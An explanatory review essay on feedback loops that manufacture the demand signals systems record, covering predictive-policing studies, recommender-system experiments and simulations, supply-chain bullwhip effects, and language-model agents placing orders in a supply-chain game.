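The officer in the urn model picks an area at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crime. Departments with PredPol instead send officers to a fixed number of top-ranked squares, so a square just below the cut-off gets no directed patrol. This should strengthen the feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues scattered artificial crimes evenly and at random over a map, then let PredPol's algorithm send police to the ten top-ranked regions. Clearer hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the team removed the feedback.

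However, officers follow the map only part of the time. PredPol advised them to spend about six minutes an hour in marked squares, which limits how much crime they can discover there. The lists also change a lot. Over about nine months in Jabri's data, nearly half of the squares that appeared on the main list were on it for fewer than six day shifts, while about 6% were on it for more than 100. A loop could have taken hold in those 6%, or they could simply have a lot of crime, and it's impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

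Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite US figures from 2018 showing that victims reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Reporting rates also vary between places. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, and officers would find it equally often, but A's residents report half as much of it as B's. The urn formula then gives A a third of the patrols. As long as reports have any weight, changing that weight does not alter A's share, because reports determine how patrols are split and officers' discoveries are split in the same proportion. Officers would find as much crime per visit in A as in B, but a simple count of records would not show this.

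Patrols may also affect whether residents report crimes. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research in which residents who saw the police as just and legitimate were more willing to report crimes. Heavy patrolling could therefore raise or lower the number of reports, depending on how officers behave.

The most doubtful assumption is that patrols do not deter crime, since deterrence is the main reason for sending officers to hot spots. In a square with 10 burglary reports a month, officers on patrol might prevent three burglaries and log two drug offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded. If the department trains its software on burglaries, the loop is self-correcting, because the signal falls from 10 to 7 and the square moves down the list. Training it on drug offences makes the loop self-reinforcing, because the signal rises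 from 0 to 2 and the square moves up.

### Simulations of Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore

Researchers have mostly studied these loops by simulation, because no city has a complete list of its crimes to compare with police records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, found a partial substitute for such a list for drug crime in Oakland. They built an artificial population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the areas around them.

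Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This part of the study involves no feedback, and the algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in its data.

To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac repeated the run and added 20% to the crimes recorded in each targeted square. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger gap between targeted squares and the rest, compared with the run without the extra crimes. They chose the 20% figure themselves, so the simulation shows that a loop can arise but not how strong it would be in practice. It also leaves out any crime that patrols might deter.

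PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crime. Its chief executive told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Lum answered critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), writing that the argument applied to any police data that depend on where officers look. Lum added that even a representative set of records would become unrepresentative once patrols started adding to it. PredPol's choice of offences avoids the worst case, but other developers may choose differently. For example, a 2016 forecasting contest run by the US National Institute of Justice required predictions of drug crime.

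Akpinar and colleagues tested a system that uses no incidents discovered by police. They drew on a survey in which the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia, asked roughly 10,000 people across the city's 19 urban districts whether they had been victims of a crime that year and whether they had told the police. The researchers generated artificial crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted enough of them to match its reporting rate. They fitted a model much like PredPol's to the remaining crimes.

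The predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people report more, including some with only medium crime. A simple moving average of past crimes had the same problem, so the earthquake formula was not the cause. Akpinar and colleagues had also favoured the software by generating the crimes with a model similar to the one they fitted. Their simulation contains no patrols and therefore no loop, so it shows that a department can remove the loop by ignoring what its officers discover and still send them to the wrong places.

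It is hard to predict which neighbourhoods would lose out. American research that Akpinar and colleagues review doesn't support the idea that reporting is lowest in mainly Black communities. In one study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and the attacker were both Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings.

The simulation of Baltimore by Semsar and colleagues is the most detailed of the three. It compares PredPol with older hot-spot methods, which map the density of past crimes without giving recent ones extra weight. One version used the past month of crimes and another a longer history, starting from a full year. The researchers replayed 300 days of real crime records, starting in January 2019, and sent out simulated officers each morning. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, two had a 75% chance, and so on. The next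 day's data included only detected crimes and, in some runs, reported ones. The researchers tried eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether public reports were included, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

PredPol's patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, but so did patrols under the one-month hot-spot method in six settings and under the version with a longer history in three. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was also the most accurate method in seven settings and had the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. These results suggest that a city that replaced PredPol with an ordinary hot-spot map would still have a feedback loop and might catch less crime, at least for the first year. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias usually grew faster,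 so the ranking could change over a longer period.

The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the researchers used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White neighbourhoods when they used all crimes. Even in the all-crimes simulations, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the runs. The Oakland result is evidently not a general rule about which group a loop will harm.

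The Baltimore simulation has its own weaknesses. It treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, uses one reporting rate for the whole city and leaves out deterrence. The locations of real crime also shifted during 2019, so some of the drift may reflect those changes rather than the feedback loop. The researchers limited the simulation to 300 days partly for that reason.

### The Los Angeles trial

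Evidence from real patrols is scarcer. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol delivered to dozens of US agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. A loop could produce that pattern, but so could an imbalance in the original records or a real difference in crime.

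A randomised trial can rule out more explanations. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 marked squares. An algorithm had chosen the squares on some days and a police analyst had chosen them on others, at random, and the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on 510 of these days. (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which used the same method.)

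The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and other days, either across whole divisions or inside the marked squares. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. However, squares chosen by the algorithm had about twice as many arrests as the squares marked on other days.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to better predictions, which sent officers to squares with more crime and therefore more people to arrest. To check, they divided arrests by recorded crimes in the squares. The ratio was similar on both kinds of day in two divisions, and in the third it was lower on algorithm days (8.5% against 14.9%). This is reasonable evidence for their explanation, because the ratio should have gone up if officers had been discovering many extra offences and arresting people for them.

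The trial provides much weaker evidence about loops than about arrests on a given day. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so both the algorithm and the analyst could later use anything officers recorded on an algorithm day. Any loop that built up over the months would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the trial did not examine how concentrated patrols become after long use of the algorithm.

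The comparison with analysts also limits what the result means for fairness. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, the trial would find no difference if arrests were equally biased by race under the analysts' maps and the algorithm's. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, although they think it unlikely that these rose while arrests stayed level. Since the software used reported property crime, they warn that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or offences where officers have more discretion.

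### Patrols that reduce the signal

Jabri's study comes closer to measuring the loop, because it compares squares PredPol chose and sent to police with others it chose but police never saw. On 20 November 2019, a US police department added residential and commercial burglary to the offences its PredPol maps covered. Officers received the new maps from then on, but the software kept producing the old ones in the background. Jabri used the undelivered squares to estimate the baseline demand, meaning what would have happened without the directed patrols. The estimates also account for each square's usual level of crime, its recent record and any overlap with the new maps.

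| Recorded incidents | Average per 1,000 marked squares per shift | Estimated effect of delivering the map | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to −0.01 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%. It did not seem to move into neighbouring squares, since the total for each square and its eight neighbours also fell. Traffic incidents probably rose, which makes sense because an officer usually has to be present to stop a driver. In the terms used for the earlier loops, feedback strength was negative for serious crime and probably positive for traffic.

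Calls about shots fired rose when police were nearby, although many come from the public and would therefore count as independent of patrols in the urn model. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when they see officers, or that the officers heard the shots themselves. This department also fed these calls into PredPol, so they would have helped to keep a patrolled square on the map. But serious crime fell by about five times as much as these calls rose, so the loop as a whole was probably self-correcting if the software gave every incident similar weight.

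These estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for serious crime only just excludes zero, and the effect on shots-fired calls is larger than the average number of calls, which suggests that the true effect is smaller. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, and the study relies on a senior officer's account that the change of list was random. In a second test, Jabri compared squares just above and just below PredPol's cut-off and found a 64% fall in serious crime. That test is weaker because Jabri had to reconstruct PredPol's scores with a neural network and drop the squares that the network misclassified. The March 2023 version of the study is a working paper.

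Other trials have produced mixed evidence on deterrence. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which patrols cut serious violent crime by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. So few arrests could hardly start a feedback loop based on arrest data, though officers may have recorded other things. A trial of a different prediction model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant fall in crime. In Los Angeles, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

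A self-correcting loop can still treat people unequally. Jabri found that directed patrols reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime, with no comparable reduction for Black people. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose, although that estimate is only marginally significant. These findings don't necessarily contradict the Los Angeles trial, because Jabri compared having directed patrols with not having them, while Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of directing them.

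Deterrence also makes the records harder to interpret. If patrols suppress burglary in a square, its score falls over the following weeks and the software drops it from the map. A manager who looks only at the records could conclude that the square no longer needs officers, even though the patrols caused the improvement.

### Police use since 2020

Several American cities have given up predictive policing software. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland banned it in January 2021. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica two months later. Other forces still use predictive tools. Semsar and colleagues write that police in Baltimore began using them around 2018 without first getting an independent evaluation.

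British police are adopting more AI of all kinds, as Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. They asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 uses of AI. The three groups that rated hot-spot mapping all judged it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Outsiders would struggle to carry out such checks at present. Police forces do not have to use the British government's public register of algorithmic tools, and by 2025 it contained only two police entries.

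## Recommender systems and the interest they record

Patrols affect which crimes are recorded and sometimes how many happen. A recommender system, software that picks the videos, songs or products each person sees, may also affect what people want. The scarce resource here is attention, because screen space and people's time are limited. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) groups recommenders with search engines and software that screens job applications, because all of them determine which options a person sees.

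### From ranking to retraining

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms fills its feed. When a user opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It scores each one by predicting how long the user would watch it and whether they would like or share it, then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. The predictions rely partly on an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes, as inferred from past viewing.

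The user watches some of the videos and swipes past the rest, and the platform adds these reactions to its data. It periodically retrains the model on them, which changes the scores and therefore the next feed. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. Those watch times are the demand signal, but they contain no direct information about how the user would have reacted to the videos that scored too low to appear.

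### Three visitors with the same clicks

In a hypothetical example, a website displays one large video at the top of the page and nine small ones below. For ten days a chess video is among the small ones, and three visitors, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each click on it once. The website then puts chess at the top for ten days, and each visitor clicks six times. After retraining, the software keeps chess at the top, and each visitor goes on clicking six times every ten days, so their records are identical.

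Ana clicks on whatever is at the top of the page about six days in ten, and would have clicked on gardening videos as often as chess. Ben has loved chess since childhood but rarely looks below the first video. Cleo had no interest in chess, but tried the first video on a whim and became a fan. Putting chess at the top instead of lower down the page produces a manufactured demand of five clicks per ten days for each of them. For Ana, those clicks are an effect of position; for Ben, they are latent demand that the software has found; and for Cleo, they come from a new taste.

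The website could pick out Ana by putting a gardening video at the top on randomly chosen days, much as search engines do in position experiments. Ana would click on it as often as she clicks on chess, while Ben and Cleo would click much less.

That swap can't distinguish Ben from Cleo, because both now want chess. The website would need to measure taste outside the feed, starting before chess reached the top. It could ask visitors to choose between a chess video and a gardening video shown side by side at equal size, and ask again some weeks later. Ben would choose chess both times, and Cleo only the second time. Since interests also change for other reasons, the website should ask the same question of a randomly chosen group that never gets chess at the top. If exposure creates the taste, the group that saw chess at the top will later choose it more often.

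Even this test would not distinguish Cleo from Dan, who has never seen a chess video but would love the first one he saw, because their answers would look the same. Varying the number of videos might help. If one video is enough to reveal a taste, another twenty should add little, whereas a taste built by exposure should keep growing. The difference between discovering a taste and acquiring one is probably a matter of degree.

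### How much viewing Netflix's recommendations explain

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of these effects for two million American Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. In their model, a user's chance of watching a title depends on their viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it. To estimate the bonus, they assumed that the recommender's choices were as good as random once the model had accounted for what Netflix knew about the user and the title. They then checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly gave some kinds of title more or fewer recommendations. The model predicted fairly well how viewers would switch between titles, with a correlation of 0.86.

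Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. But Netflix aims its recommendations at people who are likely to respond. Zielnicki and colleagues compared a user who is recommended a title with an average user who isn't. They attribute 51% of the difference in viewing to the first user's existing interest in it and only 7% to the effect the recommendation would have on anybody. The remaining 42% comes from targeting, because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix sends them to.

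The amount of manufactured demand again depends on which alternative the recommender is compared with. The model predicts that viewing would fall by 16% if Netflix switched to random suggestions, by 12% if it switched to a list of the most popular titles, and by 4% if it went back to the type of algorithm it used about ten years earlier.

These figures can't tell Ben from Cleo. The model lets tastes change with viewing history, but the researchers did not try to establish whether watching something alters a taste or only reveals it. The 51% for existing interest may therefore include tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. (All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the other was a paid contractor.)

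### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, the Chinese platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a small bonus to the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear, and the software switched the bonus off for each user after the first reminder.

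Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this boosted group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18% higher. At the platform's average of 1.8 hours a day, the difference in total use is a little over two minutes a day.

Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The increase in total use settled at a little under 1% and was no longer detectable after six weeks. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no difference, as one would expect. Among those with no late-night use in the week before the campaign, late-night use was slightly lower in the boosted group. The reminders may have worked on a few of these people, though the difference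 could be chance.

Most of the boosted group never saw a reminder. For users who saw one because of the bonus, the estimated increase in late-night use is 93%. This overstates the increase because it compares their extra viewing with the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at those hours. Users who get a reminder at 3 a.m. already watch at night, so their baseline is higher. The effect is still very large for a single video of under thirty seconds.

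### Whether the reminders retrained the recommender

Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally gave the recommender better data. On their account, the software had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it recommended little such content and collected few reactions that could have corrected the mistake. In their formal model, a platform changes its policy only when new data shift its estimate by enough to justify the cost of changing it. They call the range of smaller shifts the *inaction zone*.

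Suppose celebrity videos would ideally make up 10% of a user's feed, but the software's estimate is 4%. Ordinary viewing is not very informative, so the updated estimate gives the user's true taste a weight of only 0.1:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%

If the platform ignores shifts of less than two percentage points, the feed stays at 4%. The campaign forces some exposure and produces more informative reactions, which might raise the weight to 0.5. The estimate would then be 7%, so the platform would change the feed and keep the change after the campaign ends.

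Some of the results fit this account. The bonus ended on 6 May, so it can't directly explain extra viewing in June. The mix of recommended videos also changed and stayed changed. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and anime and sport also rose, while books, cars and current affairs fell. Categories that had often appeared in the feeds of users who liked celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain more.

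Luo and colleagues argue that the effect of simple persuasion or novelty would have worn off sooner and would not have rearranged so many categories. They take advertising more seriously as a rival explanation, since the reminders may have put people in the mood for celebrities and similar entertainment. That should have made users more likely to play the celebrity-related videos they received, but they became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had shifted towards entertainment and had also improved at picking videos within each category. A general fondness for the platform is an unlikely explanation, because viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change.

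Parts of this evidence are weak. Luo and colleagues did not observe retraining but inferred it from the feeds. The advertising test used only 38 categories, so it could easily miss a real link. Luo and colleagues also report that recommendations of celebrity content rose most among users who had previously received a moderate amount, as their model predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

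The gains by category also fit poorly with the idea that the software had found a hidden taste for celebrities. If it had, celebrity videos should have been among the biggest gainers. In the eight weeks after the campaign, however, the average user in the boosted group received only one extra celebrity video every five or six days, compared with more than one extra games video a day.

Another possibility is that the campaign led people to stay up later and the habit lasted. If late-night feeds always contain more games and anime than daytime feeds, people who watch more at night will receive more of both overall, even if the software has learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would test this.

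Because the platform chose the boosted group at random, the study provides strong evidence that a campaign for sleep increased late-night viewing. If data from that group also changed everyone else's feeds, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate. Retraining is a plausible reason for the effect to last, but the study doesn't establish this, or that the demand was latent. The formal model treats each user's taste as fixed, so within the model extra viewing can only come from a better match between the feed and that taste. The viewing figures could look the same if eight weeks of a different feed had changed people's tastes.

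### Variety for each person and for everyone

Few outsiders can run experiments on a platform for years, so researchers usually simulate longer feedback loops. They often examine whether recommenders narrow what people consume, and the answer can differ between individuals and the whole population. Suppose ten listeners each play only their favourite singer, a different one for each listener. A recommender suggests the same new singer to all ten, and each gives that singer half of their listening time. Every listener now hears two singers instead of one, but the new singer gets half of the group's listening, and the original ten are each played half as much as before.

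Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found a similar pattern in online shopping. They started with the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two years of purchases, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer took a recommendation with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose unaided. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and close to 1 when one product takes nearly all the sales.

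At the end of the simulation, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly with full adoption of recommendations than with none. The average customer's Gini coefficient was 11–35% lower, depending on the algorithm. Under most algorithms, total sales became more concentrated on a few products, but the most accurate algorithm left them about as concentrated as they were without recommendations.

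A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), used eight algorithms and added data from the music service Last.fm. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the simulation again suggested that recommendations mostly make individual consumption more varied, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. However, individual variety fell month after month at every adoption rate. The researchers therefore call the gain "illusory" and conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

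That conclusion goes too far. The adoption rates in the simulation include zero, and a recommender that nobody follows can't narrow anyone's choices. The rule for unaided choices is a more likely cause. It draws 40% of a customer's options from the most popular products, 40% from their own past favourites and 20% from products they have never bought, so simulated customers tend to repeat their earlier choices.

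The measure may also contribute, because a customer's Gini covers only the products they have already bought. Someone who has bought five products once each scores 0, and their first repeat purchase raises the score. Someone who buys only coffee and batteries, in equal numbers, also scores 0. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date is a better way to find the recommender's effect because that comparison has a baseline, although the baseline is an invented rule for shopping rather than the behaviour of real customers.

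Field experiments have found different effects of recommendations on the variety of what people consume. The 2025 paper cites one on a shopping site in which recommendations made individual purchases more varied and total sales less so. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) cites one on Spotify that found the reverse. At Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that the current recommender produces much more varied viewing than a popularity list or the older algorithm would, and nearly as much variety as random suggestions. The effect probably varies by algorithm and product.

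### Restaurants that drop out of the data

Unlike a streamed song, a restaurant has limited space and its customers have to travel. Weng and colleagues included both constraints in a simulation of where people eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They used phone-location records from 2016 and 2017 for 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area. The simulated residents kept the dates and lengths of their real trips, but for each food trip an algorithm recommended places within reach that still had room. The simulation covered about three years, and the algorithm retrained every week on the previous four months of visits.

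By the end of the simulation, 21–71% of restaurants and other food venues had no visitors, depending on the city and algorithm. When the researchers trained each algorithm only once, the figure was 5–30%. They attribute 55–75% of the loss to retraining. A venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, and the software then stops recommending it. The losses were concentrated in neighbourhoods that were already quiet.

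The real loss would probably be much smaller than these figures, which are not forecasts of closures. The simulated residents are a small sample of each city's diners, and in the main setting they follow the recommendations on every food trip, so nobody notices an unlisted café and walks in. In a real city, such visits would keep neglected places in the data, much as reports from the public stop the runaway feedback in the urn model of policing.

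The simulation also tracked who shares a restaurant with whom. Its segregation index is 0 if a person's time among other diners divides equally between four income groups, and 1 if they meet only one group. The results for Boston were:

| Algorithm | What it recommends | Segregation index | Venues with no simulated visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – |
| UR-POI | Places the person visits most | 0.353 | 46% |
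| ItemKNN | Places similar to those they have visited | 0.283 | 21% |
| UserKNN | Places that similar people visit | 0.225 | 62% |
| Markov | Places people often go to next | 0.182 | 47% |

The table lists the algorithms from most to least accurate at predicting people's real visits, so a company that chose purely on accuracy would pick the most segregating one. UR-POI is accurate because people tend to return to the same places, and it keeps sending them back to places already segregated by income. UserKNN mixes income groups more, but by crowding people into the same venues, it leaves more of the others empty.

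In the Boston simulation, the ranking of algorithms by segregation stayed the same when residents followed recommendations on only 25–75% of food trips. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the number of empty venues, which depends heavily on how often residents follow recommendations.

### Models in which tastes change

Weng and colleagues' simulated diners have no tastes that a recommendation could change. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers have something closer to changeable tastes, because whatever they buy on a recommendation can join their past favourites and affect later choices made without one. Neither simulation can provide evidence that real tastes change, because the researchers decided in advance how past purchases or visits would affect later ones.

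Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, make changing opinions an explicit assumption. They place opinions and articles on a scale from −1 (against some policy) to +1 (in favour). When a user clicks on an article:

next opinion = *α* × original opinion + *β* × current opinion + (1 − *α* − *β*) × article's position

When the user doesn't click, only the original and current opinions count. If *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.2, and someone starts at −1 and keeps clicking on articles at +1, their opinion settles at 0. If they gradually stop clicking, it drifts back to −1.

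Mollabagher and Naghizadeh conclude that users can protect their opinions by clicking less, but this result depends on the assumption that people keep an original opinion and drift back towards it. Without that drift (*α* = 0, which the model rules out), the same user's opinion would move all the way to +1 and stay there after they stopped clicking.

### Do recommenders create the preferences they serve?

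The claim that recommender systems create the interest they record relies on four premises with very different levels of support. None of them depends on anyone rewarding the software for changing people, which is a separate question.

A recommender system can create its own demand signals only if its recommendations change what people watch or buy. There is good evidence that they do. The sleep campaign changed viewing in a randomised experiment, and a recommendation on Netflix roughly triples an average user's chance of watching a title. The main objection is that the effect may be small, since people also search for titles and return to series they have already started. Even random suggestions would reduce viewing on Netflix by only 16%, if the model is right.

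Watching must then change what people want, as it did for Cleo, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The best evidence from these studies is that late-night viewing stayed higher for eight weeks after the sleep campaign, but latent demand or a lasting habit could explain that equally well. The Netflix study and the sleep experiment both infer preferences from viewing, which recommendations affect, so neither can show whether watching changed what people want.

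One experiment that measured attitudes separately, reported by Guess and colleagues in 2023, gives some reason for doubt. Social media users who switched from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no short-term change in their political attitudes. A taste in videos may be easier to shift than a political attitude, though, and the experiment could have missed slower changes.

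The changed preferences must also feed back into the recommender. Platforms retrain on what people watch, and Weng and colleagues' simulation suggests that retraining can greatly enlarge an effect. The strength of the loop on a real platform is much less certain. After the sleep campaign, the share of games in the feed changed by only about 0.15 percentage points, and a loop with weak feedback settles close to where it began.

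Finally, a recommender can be said to create demand only if the tastes formed in this way account for a large part of what it serves. The Netflix results appear to count against this, because existing interest explains half of the difference in viewing, and targeting works only if people already differ in how they respond. However, years of earlier recommendations may have formed that existing interest. This is a fair objection to the Netflix figure, but it isn't evidence that they did. To find out, researchers would need to vary people's recommendations at random for a long time and then test their preferences outside the feed.

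## Automated orders and retries counted as demand

When one machine sends another an order or a request, the receiver can't measure how much of it reflects what customers wanted. A click on a recommended video, by contrast, comes from a person, even when the platform prompted it.

### How a small rise in sales grows along a supply chain

Suppose a shop buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Each of the three buyers aims to hold stock equal to its last week's sales. Every week it orders what it sold, plus or minus any change in the stock it wants to hold. For simplicity, orders and goods arrive within the week. Customers buy 100 units in week 1 and 110 in every later week.

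| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders from factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2 the shop orders 120 units from the wholesaler, 110 to replace what it sold and 10 to add to its shelves. The wholesaler orders 140 from the distributor, 120 to replace what it shipped and 20 to add to its stock. The distributor replaces its 140 and adds 40, so it orders 180 from the factory. A 10% rise in sales becomes an 80% rise in orders to the factory, which fall by two-thirds a week later.

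If the stated alternative is that every firm orders exactly what customers bought, manufactured demand at the factory is 70 units in week 2, −50 in week 3 and 10 in week 4. The total is 30 because each of the three firms now holds ten more units. Firms that wait longer for deliveries need more stock, which makes the swings in orders bigger. If each firm kept two weeks' worth of stock, the factory would receive an order for 370 units in week 2.

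The *bullwhip effect* is the growth of swings in orders as they pass from retailer to supplier. In 1997 Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang identified four causes. The table illustrates one of them, *demand-signal processing*, in which firms treat incoming orders as evidence of future demand. In *order batching*, a shop that sells 10 units a week orders 40 every fourth week, so its supplier gets no orders for three weeks and then a large one. *Rationing* gives buyers a reason to exaggerate. If a supplier is filling only half of each order, a shop that needs 100 units may ask for 200. *Price variation* leads firms to stock up during a discount and order little afterwards.

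People's ordering mistakes are a further cause of the bullwhip effect. In 1989 John Sterman studied players of the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a four-firm supply chain, and found that they did not fully count goods they had ordered but not yet received. A player who is 20 units short might order an extra 20 every week until the first lot arrives. If delivery takes three weeks, 60 extra units arrive. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Croson and Donohue removed all four classic causes and the bullwhip effect remained.

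Researchers usually measure the swings by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, derive a minimum for its growth when customer demand varies at random from week to week. Let *λ* be the weight that a firm's forecast gives to the latest order, and *θ* the number of weeks of forecast demand that its target stock covers. After *k* firms, the variance of orders is at least *Γ*^*k* times that of customer demand, where:

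*Γ* = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*)

The firms in the table give all the weight to the latest order and hold one week's stock, so *λ* and *θ* are both 1 and *Γ* is 5. Giving the latest order a weight of only 0.2 reduces *Γ* to about 1.4. But if the target stock must cover three weeks, *Γ* is 2.6 even with this smoother forecast, and four such firms multiply the variance by at least 46. The model lets firms place negative orders, which in practice would mean returning goods, so it explains the mechanism better than it describes any real supply chain.

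### Language-model agents that place orders

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) put a language model in charge of each of four companies: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers wanted about 12 units per period, give or take 3, and an order normally took three periods to arrive. Each game ran for 12 periods, and in half of the games a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. Amar tested three small models and two scripted policies. The *pass-through* policy orders exactly what its customer ordered, while the *base-stock* policy uses a textbook formula to forecast demand and orders enough to bring stock up to a target. The bullwhip ratio is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

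| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Share of orders that were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Base-stock | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |

These are averages over three games without a fire. Across both conditions, the models' ratios ran from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. The textbook formula also amplifies demand a great deal, and GLM often did no worse.

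Much of the models' amplification came from batching orders. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although the game has no fixed charge per order that would make large, rare orders cheaper. The agents amplified demand even though they could post public messages, most of which shared their orders, stock or forecasts.

Some of the zeros came from failed calls rather than decisions by the model. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed because the output hit a length limit. The simulation treated each failure as an order for zero units, and the next company up the chain received that zero as demand data. Amar raised the limit and reran the games, but seven calls still failed.

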